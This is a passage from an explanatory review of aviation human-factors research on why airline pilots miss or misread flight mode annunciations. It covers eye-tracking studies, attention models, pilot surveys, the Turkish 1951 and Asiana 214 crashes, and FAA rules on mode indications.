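A second NASA experiment, in 2016, gave crews less time. Dill, Young and colleagues tracked the eyes of 22 airline pilots, flying as 11 crews (*Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data During Conditions Conducive to Loss of Airplane State*). One scenario reproduced a failure that preceded the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines flight.

At about 1,600 feet on the approach, the radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, failed. The autoflight system then behaved as if the aircraft were about to touch down, holding the engines at idle and entering the modes for landing and steering along the runway. The crew had two signs of this, a small number near the centre of the attitude display and new labels on the FMA, including IDLE. The safest response was to disconnect the automation.

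Eight of the 11 pilots flying looked at the FMA within five seconds of the failure. The pilots monitoring were slower, taking more than 18 seconds in five of the flights. All the crews eventually disconnected the automation, but several took 30 to 60 seconds, and some were fighting the autoflight system for control of the aircraft's pitch in the meantime.

Two of the flights illustrate how looking at the FMA can affect control of the aircraft's pitch. In one, the pilot monitoring looked at the FMA after two seconds and kept looking for 11 seconds. The pilot flying looked after 20 seconds, for 10 seconds, and kept the pitch fairly steady. In the other, the pilot flying glanced at the labels, but the pilot monitoring first looked after 35 seconds and did not look again for another 30. Neither pilot mentioned the new modes, and the pitch varied widely.

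Dill and colleagues suspected that some pilots had looked at the new labels without noticing them. The cockpit recordings also suggest this. After the failure, crews asked what had happened and why the aircraft was behaving that way, and in some cases nobody mentioned either the altimeter or the mode change. But a pilot might well have read IDLE and still asked why the engines had gone to idle. None of the 22 had met this failure before, so the delays show how hard it was to work out the problem as well as to notice the label.

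Each crew made one such flight, so it is also hard to separate the effect of looking at the FMA from other differences among the crews. A pilot who checks the FMA quickly may disconnect the automation sooner for other reasons.

### What a gaze recording can miss

All of these results depend on the tracker correctly identifying where a pilot was looking, which is difficult for the FMA. The FMA is a thin strip of text immediately above the attitude display, the part of the screen pilots look at most, so a small error in the measured direction of gaze can assign a look to the wrong one. Mumaw and colleagues list vibration, glare, eye colour, drooping eyelids and poor calibration among the sources of error, and they ask whether researchers should be more cautious about assigning looks to such small areas. The choice of software can also affect the results, because one program may count a brief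 pause as a fixation and another may discard it. This is a particular concern when the typical glance lasts 0.40 seconds.

Such errors could hide real looks or create false ones. Several teams using different equipment found that pilots spend little time on the labels, so the errors are less of a problem for that broad finding than for a claim that a particular pilot did or did not look at a particular change.

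Even a perfect eye tracker would not record attention. Sharp vision covers much less than 10 degrees of the visual field, and a pilot may recognise an expected change from seeing the green box appear in peripheral vision. Mumaw and Billman think a pilot who notices something meaningful this way will often look directly at it, in which case the tracker records the look but not what prompted it. Peripheral vision is less likely to be enough for recognising an unexpected change, because the pilot would still have to read the letters to know which mode had come on.

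The opposite error, looking without awareness, seems at least as important here. A pilot may look at a display while listening to the radio or thinking about something else. Dill and colleagues recorded an extreme case with the airspeed indicator, which pilots watch much more closely than the FMA. In another scenario of the 2016 experiment, the autothrottle disconnected while the aircraft was flying a holding pattern, and the experimenters had silenced the warning tone. One crew lost 84 knots over nearly two minutes, while the pilot flying looked at the airspeed indicator nine times and the pilot monitoring seven times, counting only looks longer than a second.

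Mumaw and Billman recommend combining gaze data with other evidence, such as what pilots say, what they know about the system and, above all, what they do. A correct action that depends on the label is strong evidence that the pilot noticed and understood it. The four pilots who restored VNAV PTH took such an action.

Eye movements may one day provide a more direct measure. Sarter describes research on microsaccades, tiny involuntary movements that the eye makes while it seems to be still. Their rate appears to change with mental workload and visual attention, which might help distinguish a pilot who is reading a label from one whose eyes are only pointed at it. The method still needs validation, and it requires a tracker that takes about 1,200 measurements a second, compared with 50 for the trackers in NASA's two experiments.

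## Why do pilots miss or misread an annunciation in front of them?

Eye tracking showed that pilots often did not look at a label after it changed, and that some who did look failed to act on it. Researchers have proposed that the green box around a new label may be too weak to draw the eye, or that the pilot may not be expecting a change. They have also proposed that a pilot may look at the label while thinking about something else, or read it correctly and still be unable to tell what the aircraft will do.

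### A green box among green labels

Something that suddenly appears or moves at the edge of our view tends to draw our eyes before we decide to look. The green box relies on this reflex. But the reflex depends on detecting a brief disturbance in an otherwise steady image, and people can miss even large changes if a blink, an eye movement, or motion elsewhere in the scene masks that disturbance. Psychologists call this change blindness.

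Nikolic, Orr and Sarter (2004), in *Why pilots miss the green box*, tested whether a display's surroundings could weaken the signal in this way. They used a simple laboratory simulation in which participants had to notice changes like those on an FMA. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens (2011), in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, later built a model that reproduced the results. Participants missed more changes, and were slower to notice the others, in three conditions:

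- when the change was farther from where they were looking
- when its colour was similar to the colours around it
- when the background was moving

An airline pilot who is studying the map or typing into the flight management computer sees the flight mode annunciator (FMA) only in peripheral vision. The box that marks a mode change is green, like the labels of the active modes. The attitude display and the speed and altitude scales, just below the FMA, move for much of the flight. The box may therefore be much less obvious in use than in a still picture of the display.

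*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) points out that the participants were also expecting changes. A pilot in flight has other work and may not expect the FMA to change, so the same box could be easier to miss. But the pilot may also hear the engines change or feel the nose move, and the new label stays on the display after the box disappears. The experiment is good evidence that the surroundings can make the box attract less attention, but its miss rates do not apply directly to airline flying.

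*Modeling the control of visual attention in complex workspaces* (Steelman-Allen, 2011) reports two further experiments in which participants steered along a path on a central display while watching for alerts elsewhere on the screen. The experiments varied how far away the alerts were, how much they stood out, how likely they were and how demanding the steering was. Steelman-Allen concluded that important but rarely expected alerts should be close to the central display and away from anything else that moves. The FMA is close to the attitude display, as recommended, but also close to that display's movement.

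### Whether the pilot expects a change

Sarter and Woods argued that pilots look at the FMA when they think a change is due. A model of attention called SEEV makes it possible to state this idea more precisely. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value, the four things that determine where a person looks. Wickens and colleagues define them roughly as follows:

- Salience is how much a location stands out from its background.
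- Effort is the cost of moving the eyes there, which rises with the distance between displays.
- Expectancy is how strongly the person expects to see something happen there. The model usually estimates it from how often the display changes.
- Value is the importance of the task that the display serves, multiplied by the display's relevance to that task.

Effort discourages a look and the other three encourage it, so the attractiveness of a display is:

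attractiveness = salience − effort + expectancy + value

The modeller can weight each term differently. A computer version then moves a simulated eye around the cockpit, and the eye is more likely to go to displays with higher scores.

The FMA has low expectancy because a label may stay the same for many minutes. When the model's developers simulated approaches in a highly automated cockpit, they set expectancy and value, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.1 each for the FMA and at 0.8 and 0.6 for the attitude display. They based these settings on ones that had reproduced the scanning of the 747-400 pilots, so the settings probably describe pilots' habits better than the FMA's importance to safety. This would explain why the FMA's value seems low for a display that shows what is controlling the aircraft.

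Two pilots in the climb to 14,000 feet described earlier might both be looking at the attitude display when FLC changes to ALTS. The box is equally salient and the FMA equally close for both, but one pilot knows that altitude capture is due about now and the other has lost track of it. In the model, the FMA therefore has a higher expectancy for the first pilot, whose eyes are more likely to move there.

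A small difference of this kind adds up over several seconds. A version of the model called N-SEEV, which predicts whether people notice a particular event, assumes two fixations a second. It counts an event as missed if the eyes have not reached it within 7.5 seconds, or 15 fixations. Suppose, as a simplification, that each fixation has the same chance *p* of landing on the FMA. The chance that all 15 land elsewhere is then:

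(1 − *p*)^15

The 747-400 pilots looked at the FMA about once every 16 seconds, which at two fixations a second is one fixation in 32. With no expectation of a change and no pull from the box, the chance of a miss would be:

(31/32)^15 ≈ 0.62

If expecting the change tripled the chance that each fixation landed on the FMA, it would be:

(29/32)^15 ≈ 0.23

The tripling is an invented figure, and the real model also accounts for where the pilot is looking at each moment. The 7.5-second limit is somewhat arbitrary too. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that they chose it because it best fit the data. For most changes, a pilot who looks at the label after ten seconds has not missed it in any way that matters.

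SEEV describes existing data well. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2009), in *NT-SEEV*, report a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and how the 747-400 pilots divided their attention among the displays. The correlation was above 0.95 for differences in noticing between the conditions of the green-box experiment. However, the team had adjusted the model's settings to match that experiment, so this correlation mainly shows that the model is flexible enough to describe the results.

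The *Black Swans* paper used a harder test. It pooled 25 sets of simulator data on events that pilots did not expect, such as a vehicle on the runway or a warning light on the instrument panel. Pilots missed 32% of these events. Across six conditions, the predicted and observed miss rates had a correlation of 0.73, and every prediction was within 14 percentage points of the observed rate. This is encouraging, but with only six data points, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in ten.

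The table also compares two levels of surprise in the pooled data. It gives the percentage of events that pilots missed when the event was the first thing to go wrong in an otherwise uneventful experiment, and when it came after an earlier failure that gave them some reason to be on guard.

| Location of the event | First failure | Later failure |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50 | 23 |
| Inside the cockpit | 41 | 41 |

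Expectation seems to have made a large difference for events outside the window and none for events inside the cockpit, where the FMA is. This doesn't fit well with the idea that pilots miss mode changes because they do not expect them. Wickens and colleagues were surprised and suspected that the studies they compared also differed in other ways. That seems likely to me, given how varied the studies were.

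Neither group of pilots was waiting for a particular event, so the comparison provides little evidence about a pilot who knows that altitude capture is seconds away.

*Great expectations* (Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, 2013) reports a controlled experiment on how expectation affects whether people notice alerts. Participants did a manual tracking task while watching for alerts, which were more likely in some places than in others. They missed more alerts in the unlikely places and took longer to notice the ones they caught. Clutter and distance also impaired performance more in those places. A weak signal can therefore be even harder to notice when it is unexpected, and an automatic mode change on a busy display may be both weak and unexpected.

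The 747-400 results fit this account only loosely. Pilots looked at more of the expected automatic changes than of the unexpected ones, but they failed to check about a third of the changes they made themselves. They may have skipped those because they felt sure of the result. If so, pilots are more likely to look when they know roughly when a change will come, but less likely when they also think they know what the new label will be.

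### Looking without seeing

People can fail to see something in plain view because their attention is on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In experiments Mack and Rock described in 1998, people judged which arm of a briefly displayed cross was longer. After a few trials, an extra shape appeared with the cross, and many people did not notice it. They missed it more often when the cross was off to one side and the shape appeared where their eyes were pointing.

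Studies of head-up displays like the one in Johnson and Pritchett's experiment have found something similar. In 1980, Fischer, Haines and Price found that pilots using these displays were more likely to miss an unexpected obstruction on the runway. In the data that Wickens and colleagues pooled, pilots missed 36% of unexpected events outside the window with a head-up display and 27% without one. The pilots were looking in roughly the right direction, so they plausibly missed things because they were attending to the display's symbols. But the symbols can also cover part of the view, which would cause misses even if pilots were paying attention.

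Inattentional blindness could explain why pilots in the 747-400 study who looked at the false labels almost never called out the error. It would also fit the finding that 777 pilots could remember that some mode was engaged but not which one. But gaps in knowledge or memory could also explain both results.

The purpose of a glance may also affect what a pilot takes in. Mulligan, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, distinguished two kinds of fixation in people scanning for alerts. They checked whether an alert was present with a quick look of around 0.2 seconds, and if there was one, they usually looked longer to read it. A pilot who checks the FMA only for a green box could do so without reading the letters. Once the box had disappeared, the pilot would see nothing unusual, even if the label had changed 15 seconds earlier.

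The typical glance at the FMA in the 747-400 study lasted 0.40 seconds, about twice as long as one of these checks. This does not show that the pilots were reading, because Mulligan's task was different and some of the fixations in which people responded to an alert were also short.

A pilot's attention can also drift away from the flight. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, observed airline pilots during routine monitoring. In laboratory studies, people who watch for rare events usually get worse at it over time, but these pilots did not. They missed things when other tasks interrupted them, and otherwise reported a great deal of mind-wandering. They often saved it for periods when it would do little harm, but if no such period came, their minds wandered anyway and they missed things.

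The study examined monitoring in general, so it does not show how often mind-wandering causes pilots to miss a mode change. But it suggests that removing distractions would solve only part of the problem. An automatic mode change can come after a long quiet stretch, when a pilot has little reason to think about the automation.

### One label for several behaviours

A pilot who reads the full annunciation may still not know what the aircraft will do next. In *A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function*, Sherry, Feary and colleagues (2001) traced part of this problem to the design of VNAV. They analysed a NASA research version that they considered representative of the systems on modern Boeing and Airbus aircraft.

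During descent and approach, pressing the VNAV button can start one of six trajectories, depending on the circumstances. VNAV can later switch to another without pilot input. The FMA does not have a separate label for each trajectory, so pilots may see the same label while the aircraft is doing different things. Sherry and colleagues describe both the button and the label as "overloaded".

On the 747-400, for example, the label VNAV PTH appears both when the aircraft is level in cruise, before the top of descent, and when it is following the stored path down. VNAV ALT can also appear in cruise, where the aircraft behaves the same way under either label, so a pilot could not learn the difference between the two by watching the aircraft in cruise.

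The label also leaves out much of what VNAV selects: a target altitude, a target speed and a way of using pitch and thrust to reach them. Sherry and Polson had earlier examined the software of contemporary systems and found that a typical one selected from 16 possible altitude targets and 26 possible speed targets. Pilots generally knew only the few that came up most often.

The altitude target is usually the number in the window on the mode control panel. But if the stored plan contains an altitude limit during the climb and the pilot sets a higher altitude on the panel, VNAV will level off at the limit. If the pilot sets an altitude below the aircraft while the plan is still in its climb phase, VNAV levels off immediately. During a descent, it may level off at 10,000 feet to slow the aircraft to the 250-knot speed limit that applies below that height. The FMA does not show which of these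 rules caused the aircraft to level off, so a pilot who did not expect it has to work that out.

Some changes between submodes are also hard to predict. If the aircraft gets too fast while following the stored descent path, VNAV switches from VNAV PATH to VNAV SPEED. The usual threshold is 20 knots above the planned speed, but cockpit displays generally do not show it. To predict the change, a pilot would have to know the threshold and compare the aircraft's speed with the planned speed.

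A pilot can read a correct annunciation and still be confused by what the aircraft does. For example, when a controller asks for a faster descent, the pilot may extend the airbrakes, panels that increase drag. In flight level change mode, the elevator holds the speed, so the nose drops and the aircraft descends faster. In VNAV PATH, the elevator keeps the aircraft on the stored path, so the airbrakes reduce its speed and leave the rate of descent almost unchanged. According to Sherry and colleagues, this has confused pilots.

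They also cite a survey of 203 pilots at a major US airline. Many reported problems at least occasionally: 78% found that VNAV slowed the aircraft earlier than they expected, 58% saw altitude errors they could not explain, and 43% found that VNAV failed to meet an altitude restriction. Only 20% used VNAV in descent, compared with 73% in climb. Sherry and colleagues attribute the low use in descent mainly to controllers' instructions, which often do not fit the stored plan.

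These answers show that VNAV often surprises pilots, but not how much of the surprise comes from the labels. A pilot may understand the mode and still disagree with the speed or path the computer calculated. Sherry and colleagues showed that the labels are ambiguous, but measuring how often the ambiguity misleads pilots would require comparing the same behaviour under clearer labels.

### Not looking or not understanding

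If pilots miss changes because the signal is weak, they should mainly fail to look at the FMA soon after a change. They should miss more changes when their eyes are far from the FMA or when the display around it is moving. If they miss changes because they don't expect them, they should also look late or not at all, especially when a change depends on a condition they aren't tracking. In both cases, a pilot who did look would have a good chance of reading the label correctly.

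If inattentional blindness is the cause, some pilots will look at the label and still be unable to report it, even though they could explain what the mode means if asked. If the cause is an overloaded label, pilots could read it aloud and still be surprised by what the aircraft did. Mind-wandering is harder to classify, since it could keep a pilot from looking or leave the pilot looking without taking anything in.

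The 747-400 pilots did not look at many of the mode changes, which suggests that the signals were weak or that the pilots did not expect the changes. Some pilots looked at VNAV ALT but were still surprised at the top of descent, which suggests inattentional blindness or a label they did not understand.

Wickens and colleagues put more emphasis on noticing. They cite Jones and Endsley's 1996 study of aviation, in which most breakdowns in pilots' awareness began with a failure to perceive something, and fewer with a failure to interpret it. But that study covered many kinds of information. A pilot who notices a low airspeed usually knows what it means, but is much less certain to know what VNAV ALT means.

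One cause can also lead to another. A pilot who does not know about the 20-knot threshold cannot expect the change from VNAV PATH to VNAV SPEED, and so has no reason to look at the FMA. An eye tracker would record a failure to look, but the cause would be a gap in the pilot's knowledge. Pilots may also look less at an ambiguous label, because its value in the SEEV model falls if they learn that they often can't predict from it what the aircraft will do. Sherry and colleagues found that pilots mainly judge what VNAV is doing from the aircraft's movement and thrust, and treat the FMA as a secondary source.

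A more noticeable box would help only pilots who don't look at the annunciation, while a clearer label would mainly help those who look but don't understand it. Teaching pilots VNAV's rules might help with both problems, because a pilot who can predict a mode change knows when to look and what the label means.

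## How often do missed mode changes cause trouble on real flights?

The 747-400 pilots failed to look at roughly a third of mode changes within 20 seconds. If airline pilots do the same in service, a pilot who makes 300 flights a year with ten mode changes on each (round numbers chosen for illustration) would fail to look promptly at about 1,000 changes a year. Yet the pilots in a Brazilian survey remembered an average of about two mode confusions a year, and accidents in which the crew had the wrong mode in mind are rare.

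Dividing one number by the other would not give a failure rate, because a missed look is not the same as a confusion. But the gap between the two numbers is wide enough to suggest that most missed looks have no consequence that anyone remembers.

### What pilots remember

Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade (2022), in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, surveyed 145 pilots online in June 2021. The pilots averaged 7,547 flight hours. A third (48) recalled no mode confusion in their last year of flying, about half (75) recalled one to three instances, and 22 recalled more.

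Pilots reported an average of 2.01 confusions a year, with a 95% margin of 0.40 either way. This is less precise than it looks because the pilots chose from ranges such as "1 to 3", so the average depends on the value assumed for each range. The researchers probably used the middle of each range, and 20 for the one pilot who ticked "more than 20", since doing so gives exactly 2.01. That pilot had also answered that confusion happened "rarely", and Albano and colleagues could not rule out a mistake. That pilot and one other account for 11% of all the confusions counted, and without them the average would be 1.8.

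The margin of 0.40 also does not account for the larger sources of error. The researchers recruited volunteers through an association of pilots at the airline Gol and through message groups for airline crews, and pilots with a confusion to report may have been more willing to answer. The pilots answered from memory, and the survey took place during the pandemic, when many of them had probably flown less than usual.

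The pilots most often named three VNAV submodes as having confused or surprised them: VNAV SPD (63 answers), VNAV PTH (54) and VNAV ALT (36). These made up about 61% of the answers. But 81% of the pilots flew the Boeing 737, which uses these labels, and the questionnaire listed all the modes of the 737-800 but only some Airbus ones. Pilots also use VNAV often, so it has more chances to confuse them. Albano and colleagues cite a 1995 analysis by Vakil and colleagues that is consistent with the pilots' answers. In that analysis, 62.7% of 184 US reports of trouble with automation concerned the vertical path and speed.

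Less experienced pilots reported more confusion. Only 12% of pilots with under 4,000 hours recalled no confusion in the past year, compared with 53% of those with over 12,000 hours. Experience may prevent confusion, but experienced pilots may also be less inclined to call a brief surprise "confusion".

When asked what happened as a result, 81 pilots said the flight was not affected. Another 40 had to correct the vertical path, and 12 had an unstable approach or had to abandon the landing. One ticked "accident" but gave no details. Some of the "not affected" answers may not describe a real event, because all 145 pilots answered this question, including 11 who had said earlier that they had never experienced mode confusion.

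The pilots noticed the confusion themselves in 81% of cases, and a colleague pointed it out in 17%. Alerts revealed it in only two cases, and air traffic control never did. This is an encouraging sign of how crews recover, but as in the earlier surveys, the count excludes confusions that nobody discovered.

### What the FAA's working group counted

Accident and incident records have the opposite problem, because they contain only flights on which something went wrong. In a review for the FAA, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) examined 26 accidents and 20 major incidents from around the world, along with 734 reports that US pilots and controllers had voluntarily submitted to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The group's members came from regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots' unions and universities, and included Sarter and Woods.

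The group selected events that involved the autopilot, the flight management computer and related systems. Its percentages are shares of those events, and it warned readers not to treat them as rates for all accidents or all flights. The table shows the percentages for three of its categories.

| Issue | Accidents | Major incidents | ASRS reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation behaved in an unexpected or unexplained way | 46 | 60 | 38 |
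| Pilots understood the automation inadequately | 34 | 30 | 5 |
| Pilots were "out of the loop" and unready to take control | 54 | 50 | 12 |

None of these categories is a count of missed annunciations. Automation may behave unexpectedly because a crew missed a mode change or because a sensor failed, and more than half of the major incidents involved a malfunction. The figure for poor understanding in the ASRS reports may be low partly because pilots wrote them, and pilots have trouble reporting gaps in their own understanding.

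The working group reports "mode selection errors", which sound closer to the subject, in 27% of accidents, or about seven of the 26. However, according to an appendix to the same report, the reviewers identified only two such errors in the accidents and none in the major incidents. One was a misunderstanding of how the aircraft behaves in VNAV during a descent, and the other was a lack of knowledge about the autopilot. Selecting the wrong mode is also a different error from failing to notice a change. The 27% is therefore poor evidence of how often missed changes contribute to accidents.

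Avi-Go's web article *Automation Surprise* misreports two other figures from this report. It gives 23% of accidents and 45% of incidents as the FAA's figures for automation surprise, but in the report the 23% is for automation that used a different control strategy from the pilots', and the 45% is for automation that worked poorly in unusual conditions. The article also credits the Brazilian survey to the wrong researcher.

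The working group also had data from 9,155 ordinary flights with trained observers in the cockpit, so the accidents can be compared with normal operations. Crews made cross-checking errors, such as failing to verify the other pilot's entry or mode selection, in almost 60% of the accidents, more than twice the share on the observed flights.

The comparison suggests that poor cross-checking makes an accident more likely. But if the share on ordinary flights was anywhere near a quarter, the vast majority of these errors had no serious consequences. The observers' written accounts support this, because they rarely linked a failed cross-check to a flight path problem.

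### Turkish Airlines 1951

Accident investigations provide little evidence of how often missed mode changes cause trouble, but they can show how a single mode change leads to a crash. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam with a faulty radar altimeter on the captain's side. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), this altimeter showed a height of −8 feet, and the autothrottle used that value. The first officer was flying from the right-hand seat with the autopilot on that side engaged, which received the correct height from a second altimeter.

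The aircraft levelled off at 2,000 feet with the autopilot in altitude hold. Air traffic control then turned it towards the runway so close in that it was above the normal descent path. According to the timeline in AeroSafety World (2010), the aircraft captured the beam marking the runway's centreline between 10:24:09 and 10:24:23, and the crew selected vertical speed mode to descend to the path.

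At that point the autothrottle label read RETARD, and the engines went to idle. It should have read MCP SPD, which means the autothrottle is holding the speed set on the mode control panel.

*Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), a study for the Dutch Safety Board, explained that RETARD can stand for either of two modes on the 737. One, used in descents, brings the engines to idle and normally gives way to a mode labelled ARM, in which the pilots can move the thrust levers and the system guards against low speed. The other, used in the last moments of an automatic landing, keeps the engines at idle, does not hold a speed, and pulls the levers back if a pilot pushes them forward. The autothrottle had entered the landing mode because the false height and the aircraft's configuration met the conditions for it, but the label FLARE, which might have alerted the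 pilots, did not appear.

For about 70 seconds the aircraft lost height and speed, as the crew wanted. It reached the descent path and the autopilot began to follow it, while the autothrottle label still showed RETARD. At 10:25:23, at 750 feet, the speed fell below the 144 knots the crew had selected. The engines should then have sped up, but they stayed at idle. The autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft on the path, which slowed it further.

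The crew were working through the landing checklist. At 126 knots, the frame around the airspeed reading changed colour and flashed. RETARD had been on the display for about a minute and a half when, at 10:25:47 and 460 feet, the control column began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall.

The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain then took control, which probably interrupted the movement, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. By the time the levers were fully forward, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft had stalled and was too low to recover. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

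It is unclear whether the crew failed to see RETARD or failed to understand it. Nobody recorded where they were looking, and Dekker acknowledges that the data can never fully settle why the pilots acted as they did. A pilot who read the label could easily have taken it as confirmation, because the crew wanted idle thrust and "retard" describes pulling the levers back to idle. To see the problem, they had to know that MCP SPD should have been there instead. The first officer probably did not know this, since it was only their 17th flight leg in a 737. The captain had nearly 11,000 hours on the type and might have known.

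The crew knew that the left altimeter was giving trouble, and may have thought that using the right-hand autopilot protected them from it. But the autothrottle still took its height from the left altimeter. This was not in the pilots' manuals, which made the error harder to find.

The Dutch Safety Board put more weight on the crew's failure to monitor airspeed and pitch, and on their failure to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet when they had not finished preparing to land. The two accounts seem to fit different parts of the flight. Until the speed fell below 144 knots, the only sign that the autothrottle would not hold the speed was RETARD, which was ambiguous. In the last 24 seconds before the stall warning, the pilots could have found the problem from the airspeed alone.

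### Asiana 214

The mode label on Asiana Flight 214 had a clearer meaning, but none of the crew noted it. On 6 July 2013, their Boeing 777 was too high on a visual approach to San Francisco. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change, shown as FLCH SPD on the 777. The altitude set on the mode control panel was 3,000 feet, which was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb, as in the earlier example.

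According to *Operational Factors*, a presentation by NTSB investigators, the pilot flying did not call out the new mode. The pilot monitoring was about to extend the flaps. According to AIN's aviation news report *Asiana 214*, the pilot monitoring most likely missed the change while waiting for the aircraft to slow to the right speed for the flaps.

The pilot flying reacted to the climb by disconnecting the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers to idle. This changed the autothrottle label to HOLD, a mode in which the autothrottle does not move the levers or control airspeed. The pilot then lowered the nose to descend faster. According to the NTSB, neither the two pilots nor the observer behind them noted the mode change.

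The crew could still have restored speed control by accident if they had followed Asiana's procedure for visual approaches, which was to switch off both flight directors together before the pilot monitoring switched one back on. AIN reports that having both off at once would have reset the autothrottle to control airspeed. The crew switched them off at different times, so one was always on.

At 500 feet the aircraft was only slightly above the correct path, but its engines were at idle and nothing was maintaining its speed. It became too slow, sank below the path and hit a seawall short of the runway. Code7700's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* lists three deaths among the 291 passengers.

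The Asiana crash is a better example of an unseen label than the Turkish crash because investigators found that nobody noted HOLD. But "did not note" could mean that the pilots never looked or that they looked without taking it in. The NTSB's contributing factors, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, included complex autothrottle and autopilot systems that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The NTSB also asked the FAA to require better 777 training on autothrottle modes. A pilot who did not know that pulling back the levers in FLCH SPD would activate HOLD had no particular reason to look for it.

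The 1992 crash near Strasbourg, on which Johnson and Pritchett modeled their experiment, involved a mode the crew had selected themselves. In the accident report, as quoted by Rosenkrans, investigators attributed the steep descent to an unintentional command by the crew, who believed they had selected a different vertical mode.

### Why most misses end harmlessly

In the Turkish and Asiana crashes, the engines went to idle when the crew wanted idle thrust, so the aircraft's behaviour gave no warning until the aircraft was slow and close to the ground. Most missed changes happen in easier circumstances.

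A missed mode change often causes no trouble because the new mode is the right one. For example, an aircraft that captures its cleared altitude will level off there whether or not the pilots read the annunciator. Pilots can also learn about a change without reading the annunciator. Albano and colleagues cite Polson and Javaux (2001), who argued that pilots confirm a new mode partly from the thrust indications, throttle movement and the aircraft's response.

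Crews usually have time to discover that the mode is wrong. Rosenkrans describes a DC-9 first officer who was cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe at 34,000 feet and accidentally switched the autopilot from altitude hold to a climb mode. Light turbulence hid the slow climb from both pilots. An altitude alert sounded at 34,250 feet, and the first officer disconnected the autopilot and descended. The aircraft deviated from its altitude by about 300 feet.

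In another case, turbulence from a preceding aircraft switched a 737's roll mode from heading select to control wheel steering, in which the autopilot follows the pilot's movements of the control wheel. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft turned past its assigned heading. It was about 70 degrees off course by the time air traffic control caught the error, though nobody was hurt.

### Why nobody has a reliable rate

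Few missed changes leave a record because so many are harmless. The DC-9 crew had something to report because an alert sounded. If the first officer had noticed the climb mode after climbing only 50 feet, the crew might not have filed a report. If the mode hadn't caused a climb, perhaps neither pilot would ever have known they had missed the change.

Counts of voluntary reports also depend on local events. Almost 60% of the ASRS reports that the working group reviewed involved an aircraft straying sideways from its route. When the group plotted these reports by month, the number peaked around late 2005, when Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth had introduced new departure routes that crews had trouble flying. The peak reflects a problem at two airports, so it doesn't show a change in how well pilots everywhere monitored their automation.

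Accident investigators have much better data, but only on a few flights. A flight recorder can show when a mode changed, and a voice recorder can show whether anyone mentioned it, but neither shows whether a pilot who said nothing read the label. The working group warned that investigators usually cannot reconstruct pilots' intentions and decisions with much confidence, and suggested that investigators may lack the data to identify some mode selection errors.

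Observing ordinary flights avoids some of these problems, but serious outcomes are too rare to measure this way. If missed mode changes caused an accident once in every million flights (another figure chosen for illustration), the chance of seeing even one such accident in 9,155 flights would be less than 1%. Observers could instead try to count missed mode changes, but like the observer in Sarter and Woods's experiment, they could not tell which part of the display a pilot was reading. Measuring a usable rate would probably require eye-tracking data from ordinary airline flights, matched with the recorded mode changes and with what each crew did next.

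## Do more noticeable annunciations help?

The 747-400 pilots failed to look at about a third of mode changes within 20 seconds, even though a green box marked each one. Researchers have therefore tried stronger signals, including brighter labels, vibrations on the wrist, borders around the airspeed and altitude, and spoken alerts for pilots who have not looked. Several of these helped people notice changes in a simulator. None of the experiments tested whether pilots who noticed a mode change then responded correctly.

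### What the US rule requires

US regulations require an airliner to indicate mode changes but do not specify how noticeable the indication must be. An earlier version, the FAA's *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329* (1978), required only an indication of the current mode, and only if the autopilot could follow navigation equipment. The FAA replaced it in 2006, partly because of accidents in which crews had struggled with automation. The Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), which explains the new rule, cites the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, in which the crew and the autopilot worked against each other and 264 people died.

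*§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, as now in force in the eCFR, requires an indication of the current mode, "including any armed modes, transitions, and reversions". A reversion is an automatic fallback to another mode. For example, the 737 switches from vertical speed to level change when it cannot hold its speed. Manufacturers must also arrange the indications logically and make them visible in all expected lighting.

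The rule is stricter about disconnections than about mode changes, which need only an indication. When the autopilot disconnects, each pilot must get a visible and audible warning that differs from every other warning in the cockpit. On Asiana 214, the autothrottle stayed on when it entered HOLD, so this rule would not have required a sound for that change. A separate paragraph requires protection against unsafe speeds, and the FAA accepts an alert that prompts the pilot to step in as one way to provide it.

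The rule took effect on 11 May 2006 and applies to new designs and to significant changes to existing ones, except where compliance is impractical. The FAA's advice to box or flash a new label for about ten seconds is in the accompanying guidance, not in the rule, and the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) states that manufacturers may comply in other ways.

The display in the 747-400 study already showed armed modes and drew a box around each change, so it would probably meet the 2006 requirement for mode indications.

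### Signals at the edge of vision and on the wrist

Most cockpits make little use of peripheral vision or touch. A signal that uses either could reach a pilot who is reading something else.

Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes two experiments that tested this idea, by Nikolic and Sarter (2001) and Sklar and Sarter (1999). Flight instructors flew a desktop simulator of a modern airliner. Their flying tasks ranged from none, with the autopilot on, to managing the automation, which was the hardest. They also had to report uncommanded mode changes and other events, such as nearby traffic.

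Nikolic and Sarter compared a standard flight mode annunciator (FMA) with a more conspicuous version and with a strip across the bottom of both monitors. Pilots with either of the new displays noticed more mode changes and responded faster. They were no worse at following the flight path or spotting traffic. They still missed a considerable number of changes, which Sarter attributes partly to the moving, similarly coloured background. The green-box experiment later showed that such a background could weaken this kind of signal.

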